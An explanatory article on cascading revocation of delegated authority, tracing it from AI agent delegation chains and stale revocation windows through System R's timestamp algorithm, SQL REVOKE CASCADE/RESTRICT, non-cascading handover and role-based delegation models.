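# Cascading revocation of delegated authority in human and AI systems

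## What it means to revoke delegated authority

Delegation is when someone who holds authority (the delegator) permits another party (the delegate) to use it on their behalf. For example, the owner of a building firm may let a site manager sign orders, or a computer user may let a program read her email. Revocation is the withdrawal of that permission, usually before it would have expired. Law and computing have both had to deal with cases where the delegate has already passed some of the authority to others by the time the delegator decides to revoke it.

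*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from splitting a task into parts, because delegation also gives the delegate authority to act and responsibility for the result. A roofer who measures a roof for a quotation has only a task. If the site manager gives him a key to the yard and lets him order timber on the firm's account, he also has authority, which someone may later want to revoke.

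He will usually hold less than the site manager does. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, call this narrowing attenuation. The roofer may in turn let a scaffolding company use part of what he has. A series of grants like this, in which each holder of authority passes some of it to the next, is a delegation chain. Chains run through software as well. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a short one: a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to carry out the transfer. An AI agent in this sense is a program in which a language model picks actions and takes them through tools such as a mail account or a database. An agent that another agent has appointed or started is a subagent. (Agency law uses the same word for a person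 with a defined legal status.)

When a delegator revokes authority, the revocation can stop at the delegate or cascade, also withdrawing whatever authority the delegate passed on, down the whole chain. The usual argument for cascading is that nobody can give what they do not have, so if a manager gave a roofer permission to work and the manager's authority is revoked, the roofer's permission ends too. But a firm that dismisses its personnel officer does not want to dismiss everyone that officer hired, because it now regards those appointments as its own. Lawmakers and software designers choose whether a grant remains valid after the grant above it is revoked, and they have made different choices.

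### Four things that a revocation may end

Suppose the firm dismisses the site manager on a Friday. The owner's letter ends her right to act for the firm, but her roofer still has a working key that she gave him. The owner changes the lock, but the roofer is already on the roof and hasn't heard about the dismissal. Someone sends him home. On Monday, the timber he ordered the week before arrives, followed by the invoice.

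The owner had to deal separately with the right to act, the credential that proves the right, the running activity that uses it, and the effects already under way. In software the credential is often a token, a string of characters that a program presents to gain access. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on software that acts inside a person's online account, treats invalidating active credentials and stopping pending automated work as distinct duties, both of which revocation should fulfill without closing the account.

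A credential represents a right to act but is not the right itself. Bucci and Lu observe that a token or an access setting can record that a system may perform a class of actions while leaving out the conditions and purposes of the original grant. Either the credential or the right can also be lost without the other, as when an employee loses her badge but not her job, or keeps the badge after being dismissed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the common-law position that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but does not, by itself, end the authority that the agent appears to have. Suppose the owner has long presented the site manager as the firm's buyer, and after her dismissal she places an order with a timber merchant who deals with her in good faith and hasn't heard of it. The firm is still bound by the order, even if the merchant never asked for a key or a badge, because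 he relied on her apparent authority.

Revoking a credential may not stop an activity already under way, because the activity may have needed the credential only at the start. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent's task that places a message in a queue (a list of jobs for another machine to do later) and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then shuts the task down and sees three signs of success: the software acknowledges the request to cancel, the issuer revokes the token, and the local process (the running program) exits. All three signs are accurate, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

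Zhu and Wang ran late effects of this kind through a small test suite. The late effect went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that only retired the authority at its source. It did not go through in two runs that also placed a block at the point where the effect would occur. The suite involved no real outside providers, so it shows that late effects can go through, but not how often they do. A process, credential or task that continues after its parent has ended is called an orphan. The queued message and the roofer's key are both examples.

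Revocation cannot undo some effects. Tomašev and colleagues give the examples of a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to someone outside. The lorry falls in between, since a phone call to the merchant might still turn it round. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion article from a vendor of compliance software, compares an agent with a departing engineer, whose company collects her laptop and badge and reassigns her open tickets. Merely deleting an agent from a dashboard may leave behind a working token, a job scheduled for next week and a payment still being processed. The article proposes recording two times for every retired agent: when its identity was disabled, and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, the agent is still at work. This test is good and takes little effort, but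 it can only catch logged actions.

### The five-party example

The owner (P) authorises the site manager (A) and the office manager (B), who each authorise the roofer (C). The roofer authorises the scaffolding company (D). P then withdraws A's authority.

```
        P
       / \
      A   B
       \ /
        C
        |
        D
```

Each later section examines what happens to C and D in a different system, from databases and courts to networks of AI agents.

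Without B, the remaining parties form a tree, meaning that every delegate has exactly one parent, the party that granted its authority. Revoking A's authority removes the only route from P to C, and therefore the only route to D. The cascade is easy to carry out by following the grants down from A and cancelling each one. Parties outside that branch don't affect the result, so they don't need to be consulted.

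If B is restored, C has two parents. The parties now form a graph, a network in which more than one route may lead to the same party. C has independent support, a second valid source of the same authority that does not pass through the revoked delegate. If one intact route back to P is enough, A loses its authority and C and D keep theirs. The walk downward from A would instead cancel C's and D's authority too. This is over-revocation, the withdrawal of authority from a delegate who still has independent support, as when the roofer is locked out of a yard where the office manager is expecting him.

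*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for revocation among AI agents, analyses almost the same graph, except that A revokes C's authority and P does not revoke A's. No agent should then lose authority, but the downward cascade wrongly removes C and D. The paper also formally defines the exact set to revoke. Liu, Yu and Jiang traced 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems, and found that 13 contained an agent with more than one parent. The sample is too small to show how common sharing is, but it does show that sharing occurs in real agent software. Shared credentials cause a cruder form of over-revocation. Help Net Security describes an agent that shares one token with two other automations, so cancelling the token stops all three.

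Someone has to know about B to treat C correctly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises the VERA rule as keeping access to a shared agent while at least one independent path remains valid. Only someone with a current record of every grant to C can check that condition. If B works for another company, A's records won't include B's grant, and P's may not either.

Even someone who can see the whole graph needs to know the firm's policy to tell whether C keeps its permission. The policy might be that one intact route is enough, but a firm could require more. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists among its types of delegation a group form that is valid only if several principals approve it. If the owner had required both managers to approve every contractor, the loss of A alone would end C's permission, even though the graph would be the same.

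B may also have granted less than A did. Suppose A let the roofer, C, enter the yard and order timber, while B only let him enter. After A revokes its grant, C may still enter but may not order. If he goes on ordering, that is under-revocation, which means a delegate keeps authority it should have lost. D keeps permission to enter if C passed that on, but loses any permission to order. Zhu and Wang describe a subtler case, in which C rightly keeps its authority from B but carries on with the job A gave it, so that A's revoked authority remains in effect under B's name. They would let C continue only after an explicit switch that ties its work to B's grant alone.

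Organisational borders also cause under-revocation. In Liu and colleagues' second example, D, the scaffolders' counterpart, belongs to a different organisation from A, so a cascade confined to A's organisation reaches C but not D. They class over-revocation as a failure of availability and correctness, because it stops legitimate work, and under-revocation as a failure of security. An operator who cannot find out whether B's grant exists must choose which failure to risk.

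In a graph, unlike a tree, withdrawing two grants together can also remove authority from more parties than withdrawing each one separately would. Suppose P withdraws A and B on the same day. Software that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will remove only A's authority in the first case, because C is still authorized through B, and only B's in the second, because C is still authorized through A. C and D then keep authority that no longer comes from P. Liu and colleagues prove the general point using the two grants to C. Removing either grant alone disconnects nobody, but removing both disconnects C.

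News of a revocation always takes time to travel, though the discussion so far has ignored this. The stale window is the time between a decision to revoke and the moment when every point of use refuses the old authority. A point of use is a place where someone or something checks the authority and the action takes effect, such as the yard gate, the merchant's counter, a database, or a tool gateway (a server that passes an agent's requests on to outside tools). The slowest point of use therefore sets the window's length. If the owner decides to revoke at nine on Monday, changes the lock at ten and tells the merchant on Wednesday, the window stays open until Wednesday.

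Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, deliberately created such a delay. They set up eight tool gateways and two relay servers, each of which passed revocations to four of the gateways, then blocked only the link between one relay and its gateways. That relay accepted, confirmed and stored the revocation, so the sender had good reason to think it had taken effect. But the relay's four gateways admitted all 112 of the calls they received, out of 225 in total, and every admitted call took effect. The result was the same in each of 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines, and no call got through after the researchers restored the link. Because the researchers caused the fault and chose how to divide the calls between the relays, the figure of 112 doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that a receipt is poor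 evidence that the stale window has closed. Faster delivery would shorten the window without removing it. Bucci and Lu note that a revocation can always coincide with an action under the old authority, and that someone has to decide in advance whether the action may finish.

### Why AI agents make the question pressing

An agent can start a subagent and hand it credentials in seconds, whereas a site manager needs days to engage a roofer. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents may start subagents and follow long delegation chains in ways that operators do not always see, and that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper of the OpenID Foundation, contrasts human identities, which change slowly and are centrally managed,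 with agents that work at high speed across organisations. It calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved, because when a user withdraws the first agent's access, no clear and immediate mechanism extends the withdrawal to tokens that the agent has already passed on. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp use the name "ghost execution" for the case where a token still passes every check and authorises actions after the purpose of the grant has ended. They add that a person who loses authority in the middle of a task stops, while an autonomous agent with no way to escalate to a human does not. This contrast is a little too neat, since the roofer also kept working until someone told him. But he would have noticed the new lock and asked about it, while an agent whose token still works gets no such sign that its authority has ended.

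## Recursive revocation of database grants

In the databases of the mid-1970s, either a central administrator or a file's creator decided who else could use the file. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, described a way to let other users share in that decision, and worked out what should happen when one of them takes a permission back. They designed the mechanism for System R, a table-based database that IBM's research laboratory was then building.

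At first, only the user who creates a table in System R has any rights over it. She can share them with the GRANT command, which names the rights (such as reading the table, or inserting, deleting and updating rows), the table and the recipients. If she adds WITH GRANT OPTION, the recipients can pass the rights on to others, creating a chain of delegation. Otherwise, the database refuses the command when a recipient tries to do so.

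A user can hold one right with the option and another without it. Suppose Ann creates a table of employees and grants Ben READ and INSERT with the option, and Xavier only READ, also with the option. Ben then grants Xavier READ and INSERT without it. Xavier can pass on READ, because Ann allowed that, but he can't pass on INSERT, which he has only from Ben. (The names here and below replace the paper's single letters, which would clash with the five parties.)

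A user takes back a right with the REVOKE command, which works only on grants that user made. The database therefore has to record who made each grant as well as who received it. System R keeps this record in a table called SYSAUTH, with separate rows for each grantor.

### As if the grant had never happened

Griffiths and Wade define REVOKE by the state it leaves behind. If users make grants G₁, …, Gₙ of a right on a table, in that order, and somebody then revokes Gᵢ, the records must end up exactly as they would after replaying the sequence G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ.

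A right that came from a second source survives the replay. If Ann grants Xavier READ, INSERT and UPDATE, Ben grants him READ and UPDATE, and Ann then revokes INSERT and UPDATE, Xavier still has UPDATE from Ben. Revoking a grant also removes any later grants that depended on it alone. If Ann grants Xavier every right with the grant option, Xavier grants them to Yann, and Ann then revokes Xavier's rights, Xavier has no rights to grant when the replay reaches his grant to Yann, so Yann loses them too without a separate rule for cascading.

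The replay also explains why GRANT doesn't return an error when a user tries to grant more rights than she can. The database passes on whichever of the named rights she is able to grant. Suppose Xavier holds READ from Ann and INSERT from Ben, both with the grant option, and grants both to Yann in one command. Ben then revokes INSERT. In the replay, Xavier's command includes a right he can't grant. If the database rejected the whole command, Yann would lose READ too, even though Xavier still holds it from Ann.

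Griffiths and Wade wanted to get the same result without tracing the whole graph of grants each time. They could not simply leave a user and everyone below her alone whenever she lost one grant but still had another of the same right, because grants can form a circle. Suppose the right passes from the owner P to the site manager A, then to the roofer C and the scaffolding company D, leaving out the office manager B, and D grants it back to C. When P revokes A's right, A's grant to C goes too. C still has the grant from D, so both C and D would keep the right, even though neither has a chain of grants from P. Two users could arrange this deliberately, and Griffiths and Wade say their algorithm defeats that kind of collusion.

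They first describe the correct test as a search that traces the chains of grants from the user back to the table's creator and lets her keep the right if at least one chain does not pass through the revoker. Taken literally, that wording fails when the creator is the revoker, because every chain leads back to the creator. The test has to be whether at least one chain avoids the revoked grant. Unlike the replay, the search also ignores the order in which users made the grants, and this difference determines what happens to D in the five-party example.

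### The timestamp algorithm

System R gives every GRANT command a unique, increasing timestamp, which can be the real time or a counter. SYSAUTH stores this timestamp for each right, or 0 if the user doesn't have the right from that grantor. Nobody can pass on a right before receiving it, so if a user's oldest remaining source for a right dates from time 30, any grant of that right that she made before 30 has lost its support.

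To revoke a right that one user granted to another, the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. Set the recipient's entry for that right from that grantor to 0.
2. Among the recipient's remaining entries for the right that carry the grant option, find the earliest time. If there are none, use the current time.
3. Look at every grant of the right that the recipient has made. For each one made before the time found in step 2, run the whole procedure again, with the recipient now in the role of grantor.

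The paper's worked example has Ann, Ben and Cora each granting some rights over the employee table to Xavier, who passes them to Yann:

| Recipient | Grantor | READ | INSERT | DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | Ann | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Xavier | Ben | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Yann | Xavier | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Xavier | Cora | 30 | 0 | 30 |

At time 35, Ben revokes everything he granted to Xavier, which removes the second row. Xavier still has READ from grants at 15 and 30, INSERT from 15, and DELETE from 30. He made all his grants to Yann at 25. Yann keeps READ and INSERT because Xavier's earliest remaining grants of both date from 15. Xavier's earliest remaining grant of DELETE is Cora's at 30, so he could not have passed it on at 25. Yann therefore loses DELETE, though Xavier keeps it.

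A second example shows how the algorithm handles a circle of grants. Ann grants a right to Xavier, who grants it to Yann. Yann grants it back to Xavier at time 15, and Xavier later grants it to Zoe. Ann then revokes her grant. On the first pass, Xavier's only remaining source is Yann's grant at time 15, so the algorithm revokes Xavier's earlier grant to Yann but keeps his later grant to Zoe for now. On the second pass, Yann has no source left, so the algorithm revokes his grant to Xavier. Xavier then has no source either, and on the third pass Zoe loses the right too. A circle of grants can't sustain itself, because someone in it must have made a grant before receiving one from inside the circle.

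### The five parties, with dates

Give the five-party example the following times, where each number marks the grant along that line, and let P revoke A's right at 40.

```
          P
     10 /   \ 15
       A     B
     20 \   / 30
          C
          | 25
          D
```

A has no other source for the right, so the algorithm revokes A's grant to C. C still has B's grant, but that dates from 30, after C's grant to D at 25, so the algorithm revokes C's grant to D as well. D has made no grants, so the algorithm stops. C keeps the right and D loses it. Replaying the grants without P's gives the same result, because A cannot grant the right to C at 20, C cannot grant it to D at 25, and no one grants it to D after C receives it from B at 30.

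If B had made its grant to C at time 22 instead of 30, with everything else unchanged, C's earliest remaining source would predate the grant to D, so D would keep the right.

Both versions have the same graph, with an unbroken line of grants from P through B and C to D, so D would keep its access in either one under the path rule that Liu and colleagues propose for AI agents. Whether D's loss in the first version counts as over-revocation depends on what C meant by the grant. If the roofer brought in the scaffolders on the site manager's authority, it's reasonable for them to leave when she does. If he wanted them on site regardless, they lose access because of the date on the office manager's letter, and he has to let them in again.

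The same date test can give different results for people who got the same right from the same person. In an example from *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997), one user receives a right from two colleagues, at times 40 and 60, and passes it to a second user at 50 and to a third at 70. If the colleague who made the grant at 40 revokes it, the algorithm takes the right from the second user, and from anyone that user passed it to, but not from the third. Bertino and her co-authors think such cascades can be very disruptive, for instance when a promotion changes a user's rights, and they propose a form of revocation that does not cascade.

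### Fagin's correction

Suppose C expects that A may lose the right. At 35, having already received B's grant at 30, C grants the right to D a second time. P revokes A's right at 40, as before. D should now keep the right, because in the replay C's first grant to D fails but the second one works.

In the original System R scheme, D loses the right. Griffiths and Wade decided that if a user repeats a grant, the database should keep the earlier time and ignore the later one. If the later time replaced the earlier one, D's right would seem to date from 35, and some later revocation could delete a grant that D had legitimately made at 28. But keeping only the earlier time leaves the database with no record of C's grant at 35. It finds a single grant from C to D, dated 25, and deletes it because it predates B's grant at 30.

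Ronald Fagin corrected this in 1978. He showed by example that the original mechanism could stop a user from exercising or granting a right they ought to have. He changed it so that the database can hold several grants of the same kind between the same two users, each with its own timestamp, and proved that the modified mechanism was correct. In the example, the database would store both 25 and 35 for C's grants to D. The revocation removes the first and leaves the second, so D keeps the right. The algorithm must still check the grants D made, because one made at 28 no longer has support.

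According to *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, a single REVOKE removes all the copies of a grant that the same user has made. C therefore doesn't have to revoke each stored grant separately.

### Labelled grants

A may object to the version in which D keeps the right. Perhaps A gave C the right only so that C could grant it to D, and A expects D to lose it when A takes it back from C. But D keeps the right if B happens to have granted it to C early enough. Griffiths and Wade find this "unattractive but acceptable" if A doesn't mind whether D keeps it. Otherwise they see a loss of control, and A can't predict the outcome because the database does not show A what other grants C holds.

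They compare this with capability systems, in which a right is an object that its holder can copy for someone else. When C copies a capability for D, C copies either the one from A or the one from B, so it is always clear which source D's copy depends on. Revoking A's capability removes every copy descended from it and nothing else.

An optional label gives database grants the same property. In the paper's example, Ann grants Xavier all rights at time 5 under the label L1, Ben grants him the same rights at 10 without a label, and Xavier grants them to Yann at 15 under L1. If Ann revokes her grant, Yann loses the rights, even though Xavier still has them all from Ben. Yann would keep them only if Xavier had a second L1 grant from an independent source. In the example with five parties, A's grant to C and C's grant to D would carry the same label, and D would then lose the right despite B's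 grant at 22.

Labels are optional, and Griffiths and Wade give no rule that would make C repeat A's label when passing the right on. If C leaves it off, the ordinary date test applies and B's grant can again support D's right. In a capability system C wouldn't have had that choice, because every copy derives from a particular capability. The label lets two cooperating users record which chain a right belongs to, but A cannot make C use it if C wants D to keep the right.

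### Views, copies and running transactions

Users can also pass on access through a view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table. For example, Xavier can define a view over the employee table that shows only the names and salaries of staff in the toy department. If he grants the view to Yann, Yann can see that data without having any access to the table itself. If Ann later revokes Xavier's access to the table, cancelling only the grants on the table would let Yann keep reading salaries through the view.

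System R therefore records which views depend on which tables, and follows those links as well as the grants when revoking access. Dropping a view cancels the grants on it and drops any views built on top of it. The date test also applies to views, so System R drops a view if its definer's remaining access to the table began only after he defined the view. If he has lost only some of his rights over the table, System R keeps the view and recalculates his rights over it.

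Griffiths and Wade say they do not try to stop an authorised user from copying data into another table and sharing the copy. If D has read the employee table and saved the rows in a table of its own, D is the creator of the new table, and no revocation by P affects it.

System R checks a user's rights to a table once per transaction, a series of commands that the database treats as a unit. When she first uses the table, the system looks up her rights in SYSAUTH and keeps a summary in memory, which it consults for the rest of the transaction. A revocation made after that check has no effect until the transaction ends. Checking rights only when someone writes a program would miss later changes, and checking SYSAUTH before every action would be slow, since users read tables often and seldom revoke anything.

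If A has begun a transaction and read the table at time 39, P's revocation at time 40 changes SYSAUTH immediately but does not stop A. Revoked access can therefore persist until every transaction that had already passed its check ends. That might hardly matter for a quick query, but Griffiths and Wade set no upper limit on how long a transaction may run.

### CASCADE and RESTRICT in SQL

The lecture slides from Purdue describe the System R mechanism as essentially unchanged in later databases. That's fair for GRANT and REVOKE, which became part of SQL, the language most relational databases now use, but less true of the timestamps. A second set of Purdue slides describes variants that omit timestamps to reduce cascades. In those variants, a user who loses one grant of a right keeps all the grants she has made as long as she has any other grant of the same right, even a more recent one, so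 D keeps the right whether B's grant came at 22 or at 30.

Mimer SQL's *REVOKE ACCESS PRIVILEGE*, the manual page of a current database product, describes a rule of this type, in which the cascade starts only when a user loses the last instance of a right that carries the grant option. This shortcut alone fails when grants form a circle, so a database that uses it needs some other protection for that case.

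The SQL standard (ISO/IEC, 1999) defines dependence between grants without reference to time. A user's grant depends directly on any grant that gave that user the same right over the same table with the grant option. So C's grant to D depends on B's grant to C as much as on A's, even if B acted later. The standard also has the database delete duplicate grants. In System R, this caused the error that Fagin corrected, but when dates don't matter, a second identical grant adds no information the database needs.

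Griffiths and Wade's REVOKE always cascaded. The SQL standard instead requires the user to end the command with either CASCADE or RESTRICT. Fujitsu, which makes the SESAM/SQL database, explains the choice in terms of an "abandoned privilege", a right left in place after the grant that supported it has gone. With RESTRICT, the database rejects any revocation that would leave an abandoned privilege, while with CASCADE it carries out the revocation and removes those privileges too. Under RESTRICT, grantors therefore have to revoke a chain of grants from the bottom up, each withdrawing the grants they made before their own right can be revoked.

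Not every database product supports both RESTRICT and CASCADE. Microsoft's *F031-19, REVOKE statement*, which describes how its software departs from the SQL standard, notes that SQL Server 2008 R2 and 2012 did not support RESTRICT. CASCADE belongs to an optional feature of the standard, according to the conformance rules that Microsoft reproduces, so a database can meet the core requirements without it.

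PostgreSQL's *REVOKE*, the version 18 manual page for a widely used open-source database, gives RESTRICT as the default. If P revokes A's right with a plain REVOKE, the command fails because C's right from A depends on it, and A keeps access. This protects C and D from an accidental cascade, but P may not notice the failure if P overlooks the error message or uses a script that ignores it. P cannot revoke C's right from A, because users can revoke only the grants they made. P has to repeat the command with CASCADE. A then loses the right and C loses A's grant of it, but C can still use the table through B's grant. The page doesn't mention grant times, so D's position shouldn't depend on whether B acted at time 22 or time 30. Neither the standard's GRANT command nor PostgreSQL's REVOKE has a place for a label, so A can't insist on the stricter outcome.

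P could also revoke only the grant option, which would let A keep using the table but not grant access to others. That revocation also fails without CASCADE if A has already passed the right on.

A REVOKE command can succeed and still leave the user with the right. In PostgreSQL, a user has all the rights granted to her directly, to any role she belongs to (a role can stand for a group of users) and to PUBLIC, which means everybody. If P has granted reading rights to PUBLIC, revoking A's own grant doesn't stop A from reading. REVOKE ALL PRIVILEGES removes only the rights granted by the person who issues it. Before version 16, CASCADE had no effect on role memberships because PostgreSQL did not track which memberships depended on which.

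The outcome of a REVOKE also depends on which role the database records as the grantor. If the user has the necessary rights through several roles, PostgreSQL 18 doesn't specify which one the command will act for, and the manual warns that it may revoke the wrong rights or none. *Allow choosing specific grantors via GRANT/REVOKE ... GRANTED BY* (Bossart, 2026) describes a change that lets the user name the role. Before this change, for rights over tables and other objects, PostgreSQL accepted only the user's current role in the GRANTED BY clause, and even then ignored it and picked the grantor it rated "best". The change is part of version 19, which has a target release date of 19 November 2026 (Releasebot, *Postgresql Release Notes*, 2026).

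## Role delegation and revocation that does not cascade

Bertino and colleagues find a cascade too disruptive in some cases, such as a promotion. If the site manager is promoted and the owner revokes her old rights with a cascade, somebody has to reissue every grant she made that the firm still needs, and the database also invalidates any application program that relied on the lost grants. Bertino and colleagues point out that in many organisations a user's rights depend on her tasks, so a change of job regularly causes this disruption.

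### Handing over the grants

Their alternative is a second REVOKE command, for use alongside the original. When Ben uses it to take back a right he gave Dan, the database carries out two steps:

1. It finds every grant of the right that Dan made after receiving it from Ben, and adds a copy with Ben as the grantor. The copy keeps the original date, and the grant option if there was one.
2. It then runs the ordinary cascading revocation on Ben's grant to Dan.

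The cascade in step 2 does little harm because the copies rest on Ben's own right. It removes Dan's versions of the grants only where Dan has no other source to support them.

In the paper's example, Ann owns a table and grants a right over it to Ben at time 20 and to Cora at 30. Ben grants the right to Dan at 40, and Cora also grants it to Dan at 60. Dan grants it to Eve at 50 and to Finn at 70, and Eve grants it to Gil at 80. If Ben revokes Dan's right without a cascade, Ben becomes Eve's grantor, and Gil, whose right comes from Eve, is unaffected. Finn then has two grants, a copy in Ben's name and Dan's original, which Cora's grant to Dan still supports. If Cora revokes instead, she takes over only the grant to Finn, because Dan made his grant to Eve before Cora granted him the right.

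In the five-party example, with the same dates as for System R, P uses this command to revoke A's right at 40. The database copies A's grant to C into P's name, dated 20, and deletes P's grant to A and A's grant to C. C now holds the right from P and from B. C's grant to D, dated 25, stays in C's name because the command transfers only the grants that A made directly. D therefore keeps the right, which it lost in the System R cascade. P can also revoke the new grant to C, whereas it could not directly revoke A's grant to C.

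### If the site manager was dishonest

The handover happens regardless of why A made a grant. If she sold access to a stranger at time 39, the revocation at time 40 makes the stranger the owner's contractor.

Revocation without a cascade can even fail to remove A's own right. Suppose A grants the right to an accomplice at time 38, with the grant option, and the accomplice grants it back to her at time 39. An ordinary cascade defeats this by comparing the dates. Without the cascade, the database first copies A's grant to the accomplice, with P as the grantor. The accomplice's grant back to A now rests on P's own authority, so A still holds the right P has just revoked. This follows from the definition of the command, and it again allows the kind of collusion that Griffiths and Wade designed their algorithm to prevent.

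The handover also erases A's name from the records of grants. Bertino and colleagues recognise that a user may become the grantor of permissions he never gave. They suggest either giving the revoker a list of the grants that will pass into his name or keeping a log of who originally made them. The list is more useful against a dishonest manager, provided the owner reads it before confirming, because a log helps only once somebody suspects her.

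### Eight revocation schemes

Whether to cascade is only one of the choices a revoker faces. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classified the options along three dimensions, which *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini) summarises as follows.

Propagation is whether the revocation affects only the person who loses the right (local) or also the people she authorised (global). Dominance is whether the revocation also overrides grants of the same right that she received from other people. A weak revocation leaves those grants alone, while a strong one overrides them if the grantor's own authority depends on the revoker. Resilience is whether the revocation lasts. A delete removes the grant, but anyone entitled to grant the right can do so again. A negative revocation leaves the grant on record but adds a denial, which overrules existing and later grants until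 somebody lifts it.

Two options on each of three dimensions give eight schemes. In the building firm, the owner might use them on the site manager in these situations:

| Scheme | Example |
|---|---|
| Weak local delete | She moves to another site; the owner withdraws his grant, and her roofer stays. |
| Weak global delete | Her project ends; the roofer leaves too, unless the office manager also authorised him. |
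| Strong local delete | She retires; the owner also cancels the office manager's grant to her, and the roofer stays. |
| Strong global delete | She has sold yard keys; the owner cancels every grant to her and to the roofer. |
| Weak local negative | She takes a month's leave; the owner suspends his grant to her, and the roofer works on. |
| Weak global negative | The site closes for the winter; the owner suspends her permission and the roofer's with it. |
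| Strong local negative | She has a conflict of interest; no colleague can readmit her, and the roofer stays. |
| Strong global negative | The owner suspects her of theft and bars her and the people she brought in until he lifts the ban. |

System R's REVOKE is a weak global delete, and the command Bertino and colleagues added is a weak local delete. In *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, Aucher, Barker and colleagues translated all eight schemes into formal logic, partly so that a theorem prover could check their effects. They require every scheme to leave each remaining grant connected to the resource's owner by an unbroken chain. A local delete therefore needs some form of handover, since the roofer's grant would otherwise depend on someone who no longer has the right.

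Cramer and Casini found several faults in the original definitions, including one that matters for anyone revoking in a hurry. Suppose the owner has authorised both the site manager and the roofer. The manager is about to authorise the roofer as well, while the owner is about to issue a strong global delete against the manager. If the owner acts first, the roofer keeps his permission, but if the manager acts first, the roofer counts as one of her delegates and loses all access, including what the owner gave him directly. A manager who expected to be dismissed could exploit this by authorising colleagues who already had access, so that the owner's revocation would lock them out.

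The other fault arises when a revoker abuses the power. Suppose the owner gives the office manager the right to perform strong revocations, and she uses it to delete the roofer's permission. The owner finds out and takes that right away. The roofer still can't get in, because the deletion left no record of the grant the owner had made to him. Cramer and Casini would carry out every strong revocation with a denial, which can lapse when its issuer loses the power to issue it.

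Cramer and Casini also reject the weak negative schemes as contradictory, because a denial that respects everyone else's grants can't prevent someone else from restoring the right. They then split strong revocation into two kinds, one that overrides only grantors who depend on the revoker and one that overrides all grantors. These changes leave ten schemes instead of the original eight. Hagström and colleagues had intended weak negatives for temporary absences, but Cramer and Casini prefer to delete the grant in that case and leave the chain below it intact.

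### Delegating a role

Organisations often attach rights to jobs. In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles, such as project leader, and assigns users to the roles. Users have only the permissions of their roles, and a senior role includes the permissions of the roles below it.

Under the usual model, a project leader who wanted a colleague to stand in for her had to ask a security officer to assign the role. Zhang, Ahn and Chu (2003) let users do this themselves in RDM2000, the model they present in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*. They also built a prototype for police work. The model covers only human users, although they note that the concept could extend to autonomous agents.

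In their example, John, a director, delegates the role of project leader to Cathy, who delegates the junior role of project collaborator to Mark and Lewis. These delegations form a tree with John at the root. The administrator sets rules for which roles a user may delegate, what roles the recipient must already have, and how deep the tree may go. With a maximum depth of two, Cathy can delegate but Mark cannot. A depth limit doesn't restrict how many collaborators Cathy can appoint, so each delegation also has a yes-or-no setting for whether the recipient may delegate further.

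RDM2000 also divides revocation into eight types, but along different dimensions. One is whether revocation depends on the grantor. By default it does, so only Cathy can remove Mark. In the grant-independent form, according to the paper's text, any original user of the delegating role can remove him, meaning anyone a security officer assigned to that role. Under its formal rules and examples, anyone above Mark in his delegation path can, so John can remove him as well. Grant-independent revocation is useful when Cathy is ill or unwilling to remove Mark.

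Propagation works much as it does in the Hagström classification. If John revokes Cathy's role with a cascade, he also removes Mark and Lewis. Revoking only Cathy's role leaves what Zhang and colleagues call a "hole" in the tree, which John can fill by replacing Cathy as the delegator to Mark and Lewis.

In RDM2000, however, strong revocation means removing a user from the named role and from any senior role that includes it. If John revokes only Cathy's role as project leader but she also has a delegated director's role, she can still do everything a project leader can. A strong revocation takes both roles away, though it may have no effect if the revoker lacks the authority to remove one of the senior roles.

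The model handles the five-party example more crudely than System R does, because Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody can receive a role they already have. Once A has delegated a role to C, B can't delegate it to C too, so the system has no record of support for C that is independent of A. A cascading revocation of A therefore removes the role from both C and D, even though B would have been willing to delegate it to C. B then has to delegate the role to C, and C has to delegate it to D again. A non-cascading revocation avoids this by moving C under P.

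Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to cascade a revocation. The eager method walks through the tree and removes everyone immediately, which they consider difficult in a distributed system. The lazy method removes only Cathy. When Mark next tries to activate his role, the system checks each link in his path back to John and denies the activation because Cathy's link is no longer valid. They say the delay creates no opening for an attack because the check takes place at activation. That holds for roles Mark activates after the revocation. If his role is already active, the model's access rule requires only that it be active in his session and carry the permission. Unless something else ends the session, he can keep using the role until he logs out.

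A delegation can also expire after a duration set by the delegator, who must choose in advance which type of revocation will follow. John could lend Cathy his role for a three-week holiday and specify that any delegations she makes end when hers does. Without a duration, the delegation lasts until somebody revokes it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a duration can be too long or too short, and that expiry alone doesn't provide security. If Cathy's role fell into the wrong hands on the second day, it would not expire for almost three weeks.

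### Delegating a task

A delegate may need authority for only one piece of work. A workflow system is software that passes the steps of a process, such as getting two approvals for a purchase order, from person to person. *DW-RBAC* (2007) extends role-based access control so that one user in a workflow system can delegate to another and revoke the delegation when it is no longer needed. Its formal definitions separate asserting a delegation, accepting it, executing the work and revoking the delegation.

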